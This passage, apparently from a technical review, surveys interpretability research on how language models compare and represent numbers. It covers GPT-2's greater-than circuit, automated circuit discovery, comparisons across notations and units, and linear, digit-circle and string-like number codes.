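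This describes the neurons' combined effect, but not how the start year determines each neuron's activation. The neurons may use the ordered arrangement of years in the MLPs' input. When the input to MLP 8 is reduced to its two main dimensions, the start years appear in sequence, increasing clockwise. The output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, has the same order, while that of head 7.8, which isn't, does not. GPT-2's token embeddings already have this order, except that 02 to 09 sit apart from the rest, so the heads mainly have to move it to the last position and join the two groups.

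Hanna and colleagues saw a parallel with the toy networks, whose embeddings become structured as the networks start to generalise. But removing the dimensions that show the ordering hardly changed performance. This fits the modest fall, to 64.7 per cent, after the linear erasure described earlier. None of these experiments tests whether GPT-2 uses rotations.

### Other prompts, including some that need an earlier year

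Hanna and colleagues tried other prompts with the same kind of answer to see whether the circuit was useful beyond one sentence template. The last column of the table shows how much of GPT-2's performance remained when only the connections in the year-span circuit worked normally.

| Prompt | What fits | What GPT-2 predicts | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
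| A luxury good whose price ranges from 17YY to 17… dollars | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |

In the number series, a related task, GPT-2 used the whole year-span circuit plus MLP 7 and two more heads, 6.1 and 7.11. Including these raised the recovery to 90.3 per cent.

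The two prompts that need an earlier year are harder to reconcile with the idea that GPT-2 understands the comparison. It answers them with later years because it uses the same circuit, and disrupting parts of that circuit improved its answers. Another test suggests that the circuit is something like a default. Hanna and colleagues gave GPT-2 sequences of random years from one century. After short sequences, it mostly predicted a number larger than the last one. This preference faded as the sequences got longer and was gone at twenty numbers. They also traced this upward bias to the greater-than circuit.

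GPT-2 also fails to use the circuit where it would help. Any larger number would correctly continue "17YY is smaller than 17", but GPT-2 always repeats YY. Given "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicts one more than the last number, although the series goes up by two. In a descending series, its predictions spread about evenly on both sides of YY. In all these cases, it uses a different set of heads and MLPs than the circuit does.

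### Memorised or general?

Researchers could test the toy network on number pairs it hadn't seen in training. They can't test GPT-2 as cleanly on unseen cases because of the text it was trained on, so Hanna and colleagues had to base their argument on the circuit itself.

Two findings have been cited as evidence of some general ability: the vectors represent the years in order, and the same circuit handles years, prices and number series. Neither finding rules out memorisation. The MLPs could hold a lookup table that maps each start year to a stored list of later years, with the attention heads only supplying the start year. In that case, the misfires would be lookups made in the wrong context.

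Two findings are evidence against GPT-2 using general mathematics here. Removing the ordered structure did little harm, and GPT-2 could not handle "less than" or "equal to", which should be about as easy for a model that understood numerical order. Still, even a lookup table needs a way to recognise that a sentence calls for a later number and to find the right number in the sentence, and GPT-2 does both, imperfectly, across different wordings. Hanna and colleagues therefore place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and generalisation. That seems fair, though it partly reflects how little they could establish about how the MLPs compute their output.

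### An answer key for automatic searches

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers soon wrote programs to do it, and the year prompts became one of the known cases they used to check those programs. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the longer version of the circuit in their own code. On a subset of the prompts, the rebuilt circuit scored 72 per cent and GPT-2 small scored 84, so the original result held up. The original description did not specify which of the connections that affect where the heads attend should be included. Including all of them would have made them more than half of the circuit, so the team kept only those from the early MLPs.

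Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, searched only for attention heads and left the MLPs unchanged. The heads they found scored 0.761, compared with 0.768 for the heads found by hand. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a control for another automatic method, using 100 circuits drawn at random from outside the predicted circuit. Their average probability difference was negative, as it was for GPT-2 when the circuit found by hand was corrupted.

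Researchers still use this task. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses it as one of two standard tests for a new search method, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the circuit's parts and their roles to judge AI systems that try to explain other models. The list of heads has changed slightly since the 2023 paper. Hsu and colleagues' 2024 list and the one in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* both have eight heads, including an additional one, 6.1, which the text of the 2023 paper names only for the number series.

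Some later versions of the task also change which answers count as correct. In *Certified Circuits* (2026), the prompt says that the war lasted from 1799, and the model must choose between 1800 and 1840, with only 1800, the next year, counted as correct. In the original task, every later year is valid, and the prompts avoid single-token years such as 1800. A circuit that does well on the new version may be finding the next number rather than comparing two numbers, so "greater-than" results are not always about the same behaviour.

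Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) describe another limit of agreement between searches in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They cite the greater-than study as an example of a workflow that assumes each task has one mechanism. To see what happens when that assumption is false, they mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks and ran a standard search on the mixture. The search returned a single circuit that was about as faithful on both tasks as the two separate circuits. They also compared circuits for different wordings or versions of one task, in GPT-2 small and two larger models. Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs. They did not test the year prompts, but a recovery of 89.5 per cent does not by itself show that GPT-2 treats 1702 and 1798 in the same way.

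### Smaller pieces than neurons

The ten neurons fit only roughly, which may mean that neurons are the wrong units to study, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replace each MLP with a transcoder, a much wider network trained to imitate the MLP's output. A penalty in training keeps most of the transcoder's units inactive on any input, which makes the active ones easier to interpret. A unit's effect on a later unit is its activation multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights. That number is the same for all inputs, whereas a patching experiment on neurons describes only the prompts tested. The paper's detailed test case is the greater-than circuit.

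*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead decomposes the MLPs' output weights into 9,208 units across GPT-2 small. It ranks the units by their contribution to the greater-than task, then checks what the top ones respond to in ordinary encyclopaedia text. Of six top-ranked units from layers 6, 8 and 10, four were related to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. This is consistent with a circuit made largely of general-purpose components for handling numbers. The unit labels are hypotheses, though, because they come from reading twenty passages per unit.

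### The same prompts in other models

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer version of GPT-2 that its developers trained to imitate the original. The 2023 circuit compares the years in layers 8 to 11, which DistilGPT-2 does not have. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found in *What Survives Distillation?* that it can still do the task. It puts 75.0 per cent of its probability on later years, compared with 85.5 per cent for GPT-2. In DistilGPT-2, the largest contributions come from layers 4 and 5, and head 4.1 attends to the prompt in nearly the same way as GPT-2's head 9.1 (mean correlation 0.945).

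They conclude that the circuit has moved to an earlier layer in DistilGPT-2, but acknowledge that the evidence is incomplete. They call head 9.1 a comparison head, whereas in the account of Hanna and colleagues that head passes on the year and the MLPs do the comparing. A similar attention pattern is also weak evidence of a similar function, as their results on another task show. The models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with the right name. Some heads in DistilGPT-2 had attention patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of the relevant heads in GPT-2, but none of them did the same job, and DistilGPT-2 got only 35.2 per cent of the names right.

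Head 9.1 appears again in *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose method needs no corrupted prompts. The researchers write five paraphrases of each prompt and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Patterns that persist across the paraphrases should reflect the task rather than the wording. Among twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, the year and price versions of "greater than" appeared to share their computation, which supports the earlier finding that one circuit serves both.

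Two heads, 9.1 and 10.7, appeared specific to comparing numbers. Restoring only their contribution raised the lead of the correct answers by 0.32 on years and 0.40 on prices, but not on any of the other ten tasks. Nine general-purpose heads in layers 0 to 2, which helped on all twelve tasks, raised the lead more, by 0.99 on years and 0.86 on prices. One of them is head 0.1, which Hanna and colleagues had found at the start of the longer circuit.

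Head 10.7 is not in the 2023 circuit, and it may not be a number head. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list it among the "negative name movers" of the name task, and Zhang and colleagues found that the pair of heads lowers the right name's lead by 0.50. If 10.7 works against repeating something already in the prompt, it would also help with years, because the other heads strongly promote the start year, which is a wrong answer. None of these studies tested that explanation.

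Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, gave the year prompts to three models with about a billion active parameters each, roughly eight times the size of GPT-2 small: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 subnetworks in a layer. All three gave a valid later year 99.6 per cent of the time. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attend most selectively from the last position to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages.

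- In **Pythia**, accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points.
- In **OLMo**, it fell by only 0.6 points, although the average lead of valid years over invalid ones shrank from 5.0 to about 3.0.
- In **OLMoE**, it fell by 4.6 points. Disabling eight heads that normally attend to the previous token did slightly more damage, 6.0 points.

Disabling random heads from the same layers had almost no effect in any of the three models. Although all three perform the task almost perfectly, they depend on their year-reading heads to very different degrees. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have concluded that those heads play no part in OLMo. Xu disabled only attention heads, not MLPs, so the experiment doesn't show whether MLPs do the comparing in these models as they do in GPT-2.

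## How do larger models compare numbers and quantities?

GPT-2 small can only continue a text, and its greater-than circuit produces a later year even where the sentence needs an earlier one. If a model has been trained to follow instructions, researchers can ask it directly for a comparison. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters.

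### A price between two bounds

Researchers prompted Alpaca to say yes only if a price from 0.00 to 9.99 dollars fell between two bounds, such as 2.00 and 6.00 dollars. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers kept the gap between the bounds from 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because the model made errors when the gap was smaller or larger.

They wrote down four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. Because each algorithm contains a different intermediate variable, they could use distributed alignment search to test which of these variables Alpaca has. Their version of the method also learns how many directions a variable needs, which made it practical in a model of this size.

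Suppose the first prompt has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, so the answer is no. A second prompt has bounds of 3.00 and 7.00 and a price of 5.00. If Alpaca stores "the price is above the lower bound" as a yes/no variable, copying that variable from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to yes, because 1.00 is below the upper bound of 6.00. If Alpaca instead stores the pair of bounds, copying the bounds should leave the answer at no, because 1.00 isn't between 3.00 and 7.00. The table shows how often Alpaca gave the predicted answer when the copying was done at the best place in the network.

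| Variable in the algorithm | Predicted answers | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 90% | about 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 70% | about 60% |
| The pair of bounds as one unit | 72% | about 60% |

The yes/no variables fit much better. They were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and reappeared later at the final token. Directions trained on the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 worked just as well for 2.51 and 5.51. They also still worked when irrelevant text came before the question and when the answers changed from yes and no to true and false.

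These transfer tests matter because a search through thousands of directions can succeed by chance. In a LLaMA model with random weights, which could not do the task at all, the search reached up to 69 per cent, about the same as always giving the more common answer. But the directions it found scored zero on the transfer tests.

The study is now mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of causal test to a large general-purpose language model, and later researchers used the method on arithmetic. But the experiment doesn't show how Alpaca compares two prices, because "the price is above the lower bound" is already the result of a comparison.

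### Comparing years that are not in the prompt

One way to compare two numbers is to place both on a line. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, looked for such a line in Llama 3 8B, using questions such as whether one person was born before another. The prompt contains no numbers, so the model has to recall both birth years before comparing them. They also asked about years of death and the latitudes of places.

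They took the model's vectors at the last token of each name and used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions most closely related to a quantity. Five directions were enough to predict all three quantities with an R² above 0.8, meaning that the predictions accounted for more than 80% of the variation in each quantity. They then moved the vector of the second name along the first of these directions and counted how often the answer changed.

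For births and deaths, moving the vector in the chosen direction changed the model's answer much more often than moving it in a random direction. The effect was limited to roughly the first half of the layers, so the model has presumably extracted the years by the later layers. For latitude, the difference was small, possibly because Llama 3 was doing little comparison that the change could disrupt. On its best prompt, it got 56 per cent of latitude comparisons right, which is close to guessing, compared with about 75 per cent for births and deaths.

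El-Shangiti and colleagues repeated the birth-year experiment in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with similar results. But their measure counts every changed answer, even if it didn't change the way a later birth year would predict. The results therefore show that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model uses it as a year. The researchers also did not fully explore how much the results depend on the size of the push.

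### From two numbers to one answer

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced how a model gets from the two numbers to the result, which had been an open question. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a worked example, "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and then asked for the maximum of two other numbers.

Patching showed that Qwen computes the position of the larger number, then reads out the number in that position. When researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, Qwen answered 3, the first number in the new prompt. If the activations had carried the larger number itself, Qwen would have answered 60.

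The computation takes place in three layers:

1. In layer 13, the size of each number is encoded along a single direction at that number's own position.
2. In layer 14, one attention head copies the first number to the position of the second and writes it along a new direction, nearly perpendicular to the second number's. Adding the two vectors therefore loses nothing, and the pair becomes a point on a plane, like a point on a map with two coordinates. The points where the first number is larger lie on one side of a line.
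3. Neurons in the MLP of layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges. Neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a comparison that works for the whole range, and write it along one direction.

Freezing twelve neurons, six in each of the two MLPs, greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane. This split between components resembles the one in GPT-2, where attention heads supply the year and MLPs do the comparison. The final direction is a yes/no variable, like the ones in Alpaca. Qwen's number vectors also have a curved structure, related to the periodic codes that the next section covers, but this comparison relies mostly on the straight directions.

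Hindupur and colleagues give the most complete account of a comparison so far, but it covers an easy case in one model. They used two-digit numbers with different first digits so that a patch's effect would show in the first token of the answer. The first digit was therefore always enough to decide which number was larger.

### 5.7 × 10² against 580

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) tested seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, but did much worse when one was in scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The researchers generated 11,200 such mixed pairs, with numbers of two to nine digits, and began each prompt with one solved example.

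The open models answered between 50 and 70 per cent of the questions correctly; guessing would get 50 per cent. Llama 2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the solved example, regardless of the numbers themselves. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, it switched to the other position. GPT-4.1 answered 94 per cent correctly and GPT-4.1-mini 92 per cent.

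The researchers then trained linear probes on the open models' internal vectors. One set predicted the logarithm of each number from the vector at its last token. In Mistral 7B, the median error was 2.3 per cent for these prompts and 19 per cent for numbers in scientific papers. An error of 2.3 per cent is too large to answer the question above reliably, because 580 is only 1.8 per cent larger than 570. When two numbers were within about 15 per cent of each other, comparing their predicted sizes was no better than guessing.

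Another set of probes used the vector at the end of the question to predict directly which number was larger. These were right 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time. In four of the seven models, they did much better than comparing the predicted sizes when the two numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues take this as a sign that those models compare the numbers internally.

To find out whether better internal representations lead to better answers, they fine-tuned the models on 8,000 of the pairs in two ways. One used only the ordinary training objective, which rewards the right answer. The other added the probe's error to that objective:

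total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss

This pushes the model to make the comparison easy to read from its vectors at about 90 per cent of its depth, and it changes the earlier layers too.

| Model | Answers before fine-tuning | Probe | Answers after fine-tuning | Answers after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
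| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 57.3% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

The probe loss helped six of the seven models but made almost no difference to Llama 2. This is some evidence that the representation affects the answer. However, Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that probing "reveals representation, not usage", and they did not change the vectors while a model was answering.

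The title's claim that models know more than they can say is also slightly overstated. The probes learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the models had one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 8,000 pairs closed most of the gap, so some of the original failures probably occurred because the models didn't work out the task, as with Llama 2. More solved examples in the prompt helped every model and reduced most of the preferences for one position, but the small models still guessed when the numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini got 75 to 85 per cent of those comparisons right.

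This trouble with close values fits earlier findings. According to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Shah and colleagues found in 2023 that models' number representations show distance, size and ratio effects like those in people, who find close numbers harder to tell apart.

### 110 cm against 1.2 m

Units make a comparison harder because the larger number may belong to the smaller quantity. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on comparisons of lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

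They measure how close a comparison is by its margin. With numerals r₁ and r₂, and unit scales s₁ and s₂, the margin is

log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit, it is

2.04 − 0.08 + (−2) − 0 = −0.04,

so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The formula contains two cues that point in opposite directions. The numeral 110 is about 92 times as large as 1.2, which favours the first quantity (+1.96). The metre is 100 times as long as the centimetre, which favours the second (−2). In 110 m against 1.2 cm, both cues favour the first quantity and the question is easy.

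All the models were accurate when the two quantities differed by a large margin, and became less accurate as the difference approached zero. On a grid plotting the difference in numerals against the difference in units, errors clustered along the diagonal, where the two differences cancel out. Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system.

The location of the errors alone does not show that the models rely on crude cues. A model that converted the units correctly but imprecisely would fail on the same questions, because two nearly equal quantities always have conflicting cues when their units differ by a factor of ten or more. The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly each model preferred one answer, measured by the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers' tokens. They fitted simple linear formulas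 to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on new ones. The table gives the R² for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close pairs" have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so one quantity is at most about 1.6 times the other.

| What the formula uses | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each difference, in numerals and in units, exceeds certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
| Only which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
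| The exact differences in numerals and in units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Each quantity's size on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

Some of the contrast between 0.749 and 0.022 comes from the method. A straight line fitted to the whole range of margins predicts almost no preference when the margin is near zero. Even if a model converted every pair correctly and always answered with the same confidence, the margin would get a low score on close pairs. The exact differences in numerals and in units also score only 0.063, so much of the improvement comes from replacing exact values with steps.

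The second row is better evidence. A formula based only on which numeral is larger and which unit is larger gives the same result for 110 cm and 130 cm when each is compared with 1.2 m, although the first is shorter than 1.2 m and the second is longer. This formula still explains about three quarters of the variation in the model's preferences among close pairs. Some of this may be due to pairs in the same unit, for which comparing the numerals is enough.

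The cues work less well when the question mixes metric and imperial lengths. On close pairs, the thresholds reach an R² of only 0.303, and the formula that uses only the larger numeral and unit does slightly worse than always predicting the average. One likely reason is that the formula treats a metre and a yard, which differ by 9 per cent, the same way as a kilometre and a millimetre.

To test whether the cues affect the answer, Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search with two variables, the difference in numerals and the difference in units. They took each from a separate prompt. For example, "500 m or 2 m" supplies a numeral difference of 2.40, and "3 cm or 4 m" supplies a unit difference of −2. Inserting both into the question about 110 cm and 1.2 m gives a sum of 0.40, so the model should now choose 110 cm. When they inserted the values at the last token of the second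 unit, Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the layer and the training run, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Three alternative sets of variables, including the two quantities on a common scale, also beat chance but did worse at every reported layer.

### Do models convert to a common scale?

A model could convert 110 cm to 1.1 m and then compare 1.1 with 1.2. It could also compare 110 with 1.2, compare centimetres with metres, and combine the results. With exact logarithms, these are the same sum in a different order:

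(log r₁ + log s₁) − (log r₂ + log s₂) = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂).

Sasaki and colleagues' interventions support the second order. The evidence for crude cues comes from the preferences on close pairs. The interventions don't show that the computation is crude, because the rule Sasaki and colleagues used to predict the answers is exact. They call the result a "bag of heuristics", a term from Nikankin and colleagues' work on arithmetic, and say it describes the models' behaviour without identifying a unique mechanism.

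There is also some evidence for a common scale. Yuchi and colleagues trained a single linear probe on both ordinary and scientific numerals, and it could read their sizes from Mistral with an R² above 0.998. Probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.34, so the shared direction may be one of many that happen to fit both. In the experiments with units, the common-scale variables affected the answers, but less than the differences did. Models may therefore hold an approximate common scale and still rely mainly on separate comparisons of numerals and units when they have to answer immediately.

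Models can do better when they write out their working. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at examples from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version of the model that reasons in text before it answers. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as larger. The researchers did not analyse its internal computation, which is spread over many generated tokens.

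## In what form do language models hold numbers, and where does it come from?

Qwen compares two numbers mostly along straight directions, whereas the toy networks place numbers on circles. Researchers have found both arrangements in pre-trained models, along with a third that reflects how a number is spelled. They have also begun to trace where the circles come from, and their findings limit what we can conclude from seeing circles in a model.

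### A line ordered by size

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict each number from the model's vector at that number's last digit. The predictions correlated closely with the true numbers in every layer, but fewer than half came within 1 per cent of them. Non-linear probes, with a hidden layer of 256 units, had no clear advantage.

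The probes predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, so "linearly" here means that doubling a number moves it one step along the line, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The high correlation is also easier to reach than it looks, because the digit count alone accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logarithms if all numbers of a given length are equally likely. In the first layer of LLaMA-2 7B, the probe seems to have picked up little more than the digit count, since its predictions were roughly the same for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the actual values closely.

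To test whether Mistral uses the direction the probe found, Zhu and colleagues shifted the model's vectors along it in layers 14 to 19 while the model answered four-digit sums. The answer grew in 73 per cent of cases. They counted any larger answer as a success, so the direction affects the size of the answer but may not set its exact value.

Another of their experiments suggests that Mistral does not hold a number as a point on a single line. Mistral reads 5678 digit by digit, and a probe at the 6 can recover the value so far, 56. If Mistral used that value to add, replacing the vector at the 6 with the one from the second digit of 9999 would turn 5678 into 9978. Instead, Mistral answered 5678 + 1234 with 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. Replacing the vector at any of the other three positions likewise changed only the digit at that position.

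Later work supports the logarithmic spacing. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models keep numbers in order, with smaller gaps between larger numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the vectors of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, these distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences in logarithms, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for differences between the numbers themselves. Most of the 26 numbers were round, such as 30 or 500, so this test was unlikely to reveal a circle for the last digit. In the later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, pushing vectors along the logarithmic direction had little specific effect on comparisons.

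Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) linearly reconstructed numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95 in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, but the principal components explained less than 40 per cent of the embeddings' variance. They call the rest noise, though some of it could be information about digits.

### A circle for each digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) started from the mistakes that models make. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833. If a model represented numbers as positions on a line and added them with a little noise, its wrong answers should be close to 833, like 831 or 834. Levy and Geva found that answers like 633 or 823 are more likely.

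They gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when only one digit differed, as in 121 and 171. Llama was right 94 per cent of the time when the units differed, 97 per cent for the tens and 92 per cent for the hundreds. If it placed numbers on a noisy number line, it should have done best on the hundreds. Yuchi and colleagues found that close values caused trouble when the two numbers were in different notations, so that their digits did not line up.

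Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit of a number they trained a circular probe, which maps the model's vector to a point on a circle where the ten possible digits sit 36 degrees apart. They trained on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for 91 per cent of the numbers in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Probes for most other bases reached at most 20 per cent, and those for base 5 scored higher but still well below base 10.

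Mistral gives each digit its own token, so a digit-by-digit code is to be expected. Such a code is more surprising in Llama 3, which receives 375 as a single arbitrary token and must learn from text that its middle digit is 7. The Llama probes also worked to some extent on number words, which they had not been trained on, with up to 68.6 per cent accuracy for "zero" to "fifty".

Levy and Geva tried to read the whole number from one circle with 2,000 positions and succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so this one reading is too coarse to show whether the exact value is present. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) built a probe that combines many waves of different frequencies. It recovered the exact value of unseen numbers from 0 to 999 with over 80 per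 cent accuracy in nearly all layers of six models, and over 90 per cent in most. They used ordinary sentences about times, quantities, medicine and cooking. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to these sentences, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only such prompts.

To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts like "375 + 0 =" and flipped the sign of both coordinates of one circle in layer 3. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle, five digits away, so flipping the tens circle should turn 375 into 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number 15 per cent of the time for the hundreds digit, 10 per cent for the tens and 15 per cent for the units. About half of the answers were close to the intended number, for example with the changed digit off by one. A comparable shift along a linear direction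 produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time.

So the circles affect the answer, but the intervention usually fails to produce the intended one. It also needed a push 19 times the normal size, which Levy and Geva chose because it was the largest that still let Llama produce a number. They suggest that the model may also store the number in other ways, or that some information had already moved on before layer 3.

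Levy and Geva suggest that representing numbers by their digits might be useful because later layers can correct small errors. If a number is represented as a position on a line, an error of 1 per cent turns 120 into 121. If each digit is instead a point on a circle, an error of that size leaves the point still nearest to the correct digit. They presume that the base is ten because people write numbers that way.

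### Numbers as strings of characters

Text also contains numbers that are not quantities, such as the emergency number 911. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures. The first, edit distance, counts the character changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn one number into the other, so 100 and 200 are one step apart. The second is numerical and depends on the difference between the two numbers' logarithms.

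The two measures together explained 73 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The numerical measure alone explained 61 per cent, and edit distance 21 per cent. When the prompt wrapped the numbers in "str()", which marks text in programming languages, edit distance alone explained 31 per cent. With "int()", which marks whole numbers, it explained 16 per cent. Edit distance mattered more in an unfamiliar base. For Llama 3.1 70B in base 4, it explained 37 per cent and the numerical measure 34 per cent.

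The mixture sometimes leads to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked the models to choose between test tubes with 685 and 791 parts per million of a compound when they needed about 785. The second is closer, but the first shares two digits with the target. On such questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube 37 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did (0.02 and 0.41 per cent, respectively).

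In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes recovered both numerical distance and edit distance from the vector just before the rating. Distances from the numerical probe still correlated with edit distance at 0.39, so the two were not fully separate. Marjieh and colleagues did not intervene on these vectors.

### One number under all three descriptions

A vector with thousands of entries can hold a line and several circles in different directions. The table shows where 375 and four other numbers would fall.

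| Number | Position on a log line (base 2) | Hundreds circle | Tens circle | Units circle | Edits from 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 8.55 | 108° | 252° | 180° | 0 |
| 376 | 8.55 | 108° | 252° | 216° | 1 |
| 402 | 8.65 | 144° | 0° | 72° | 3 |
| 325 | 8.34 | 108° | 72° | 180° | 1 |
| 975 | 9.93 | 324° | 252° | 180° | 1 |

The number 402 is close to 375 on the line, although they share no digits. By contrast, 975 is far from 375 on the line but has the same position on two of the three circles. This overlap would make 375 and 975 seem similar as strings, so digit circles may account for part of the edit-distance effect. The match is imperfect because edit distance treats all digit changes alike, while on a circle 7 is closer to 6 than to 2.

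The line and circle descriptions can also complement each other. Suppose the line fixes a number to within 2.3 per cent, the median error that Yuchi and colleagues found for Mistral. For 375, that leaves 367 to 383. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the units circle gives the exact value. Models may not combine a line and circles this way when they add. The next section discusses one proposal, which joins them into a helix.

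A model can use different circles for different operations. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) finds a period-10 pattern for the results of both addition and subtraction in a model's late layers. A probe trained on one operation works well on the other, but the planes containing the two circles align only weakly.

### Spikes in almost everything

A number's units digit determines its remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10, and these periods recur in language models' representations of numbers. When Feucht and colleagues trained probes on Llama for every period from 1 to 150, periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out.

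In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked where such periods come from. They took the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in order and used a Fourier transform to measure how strongly the vectors repeat every T numbers. They found spikes (peaks above the neighbouring frequencies) at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and in other designs such as Mamba. They also found them in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

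The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 appear even without a model. Fu and colleagues found them when they counted how often each number occurs in a body of web text and applied the same transform to the counts, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. An embedding could therefore have these spikes just because it reflects how common each number is.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could read the remainder from the embedding. They trained several models with up to about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

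κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

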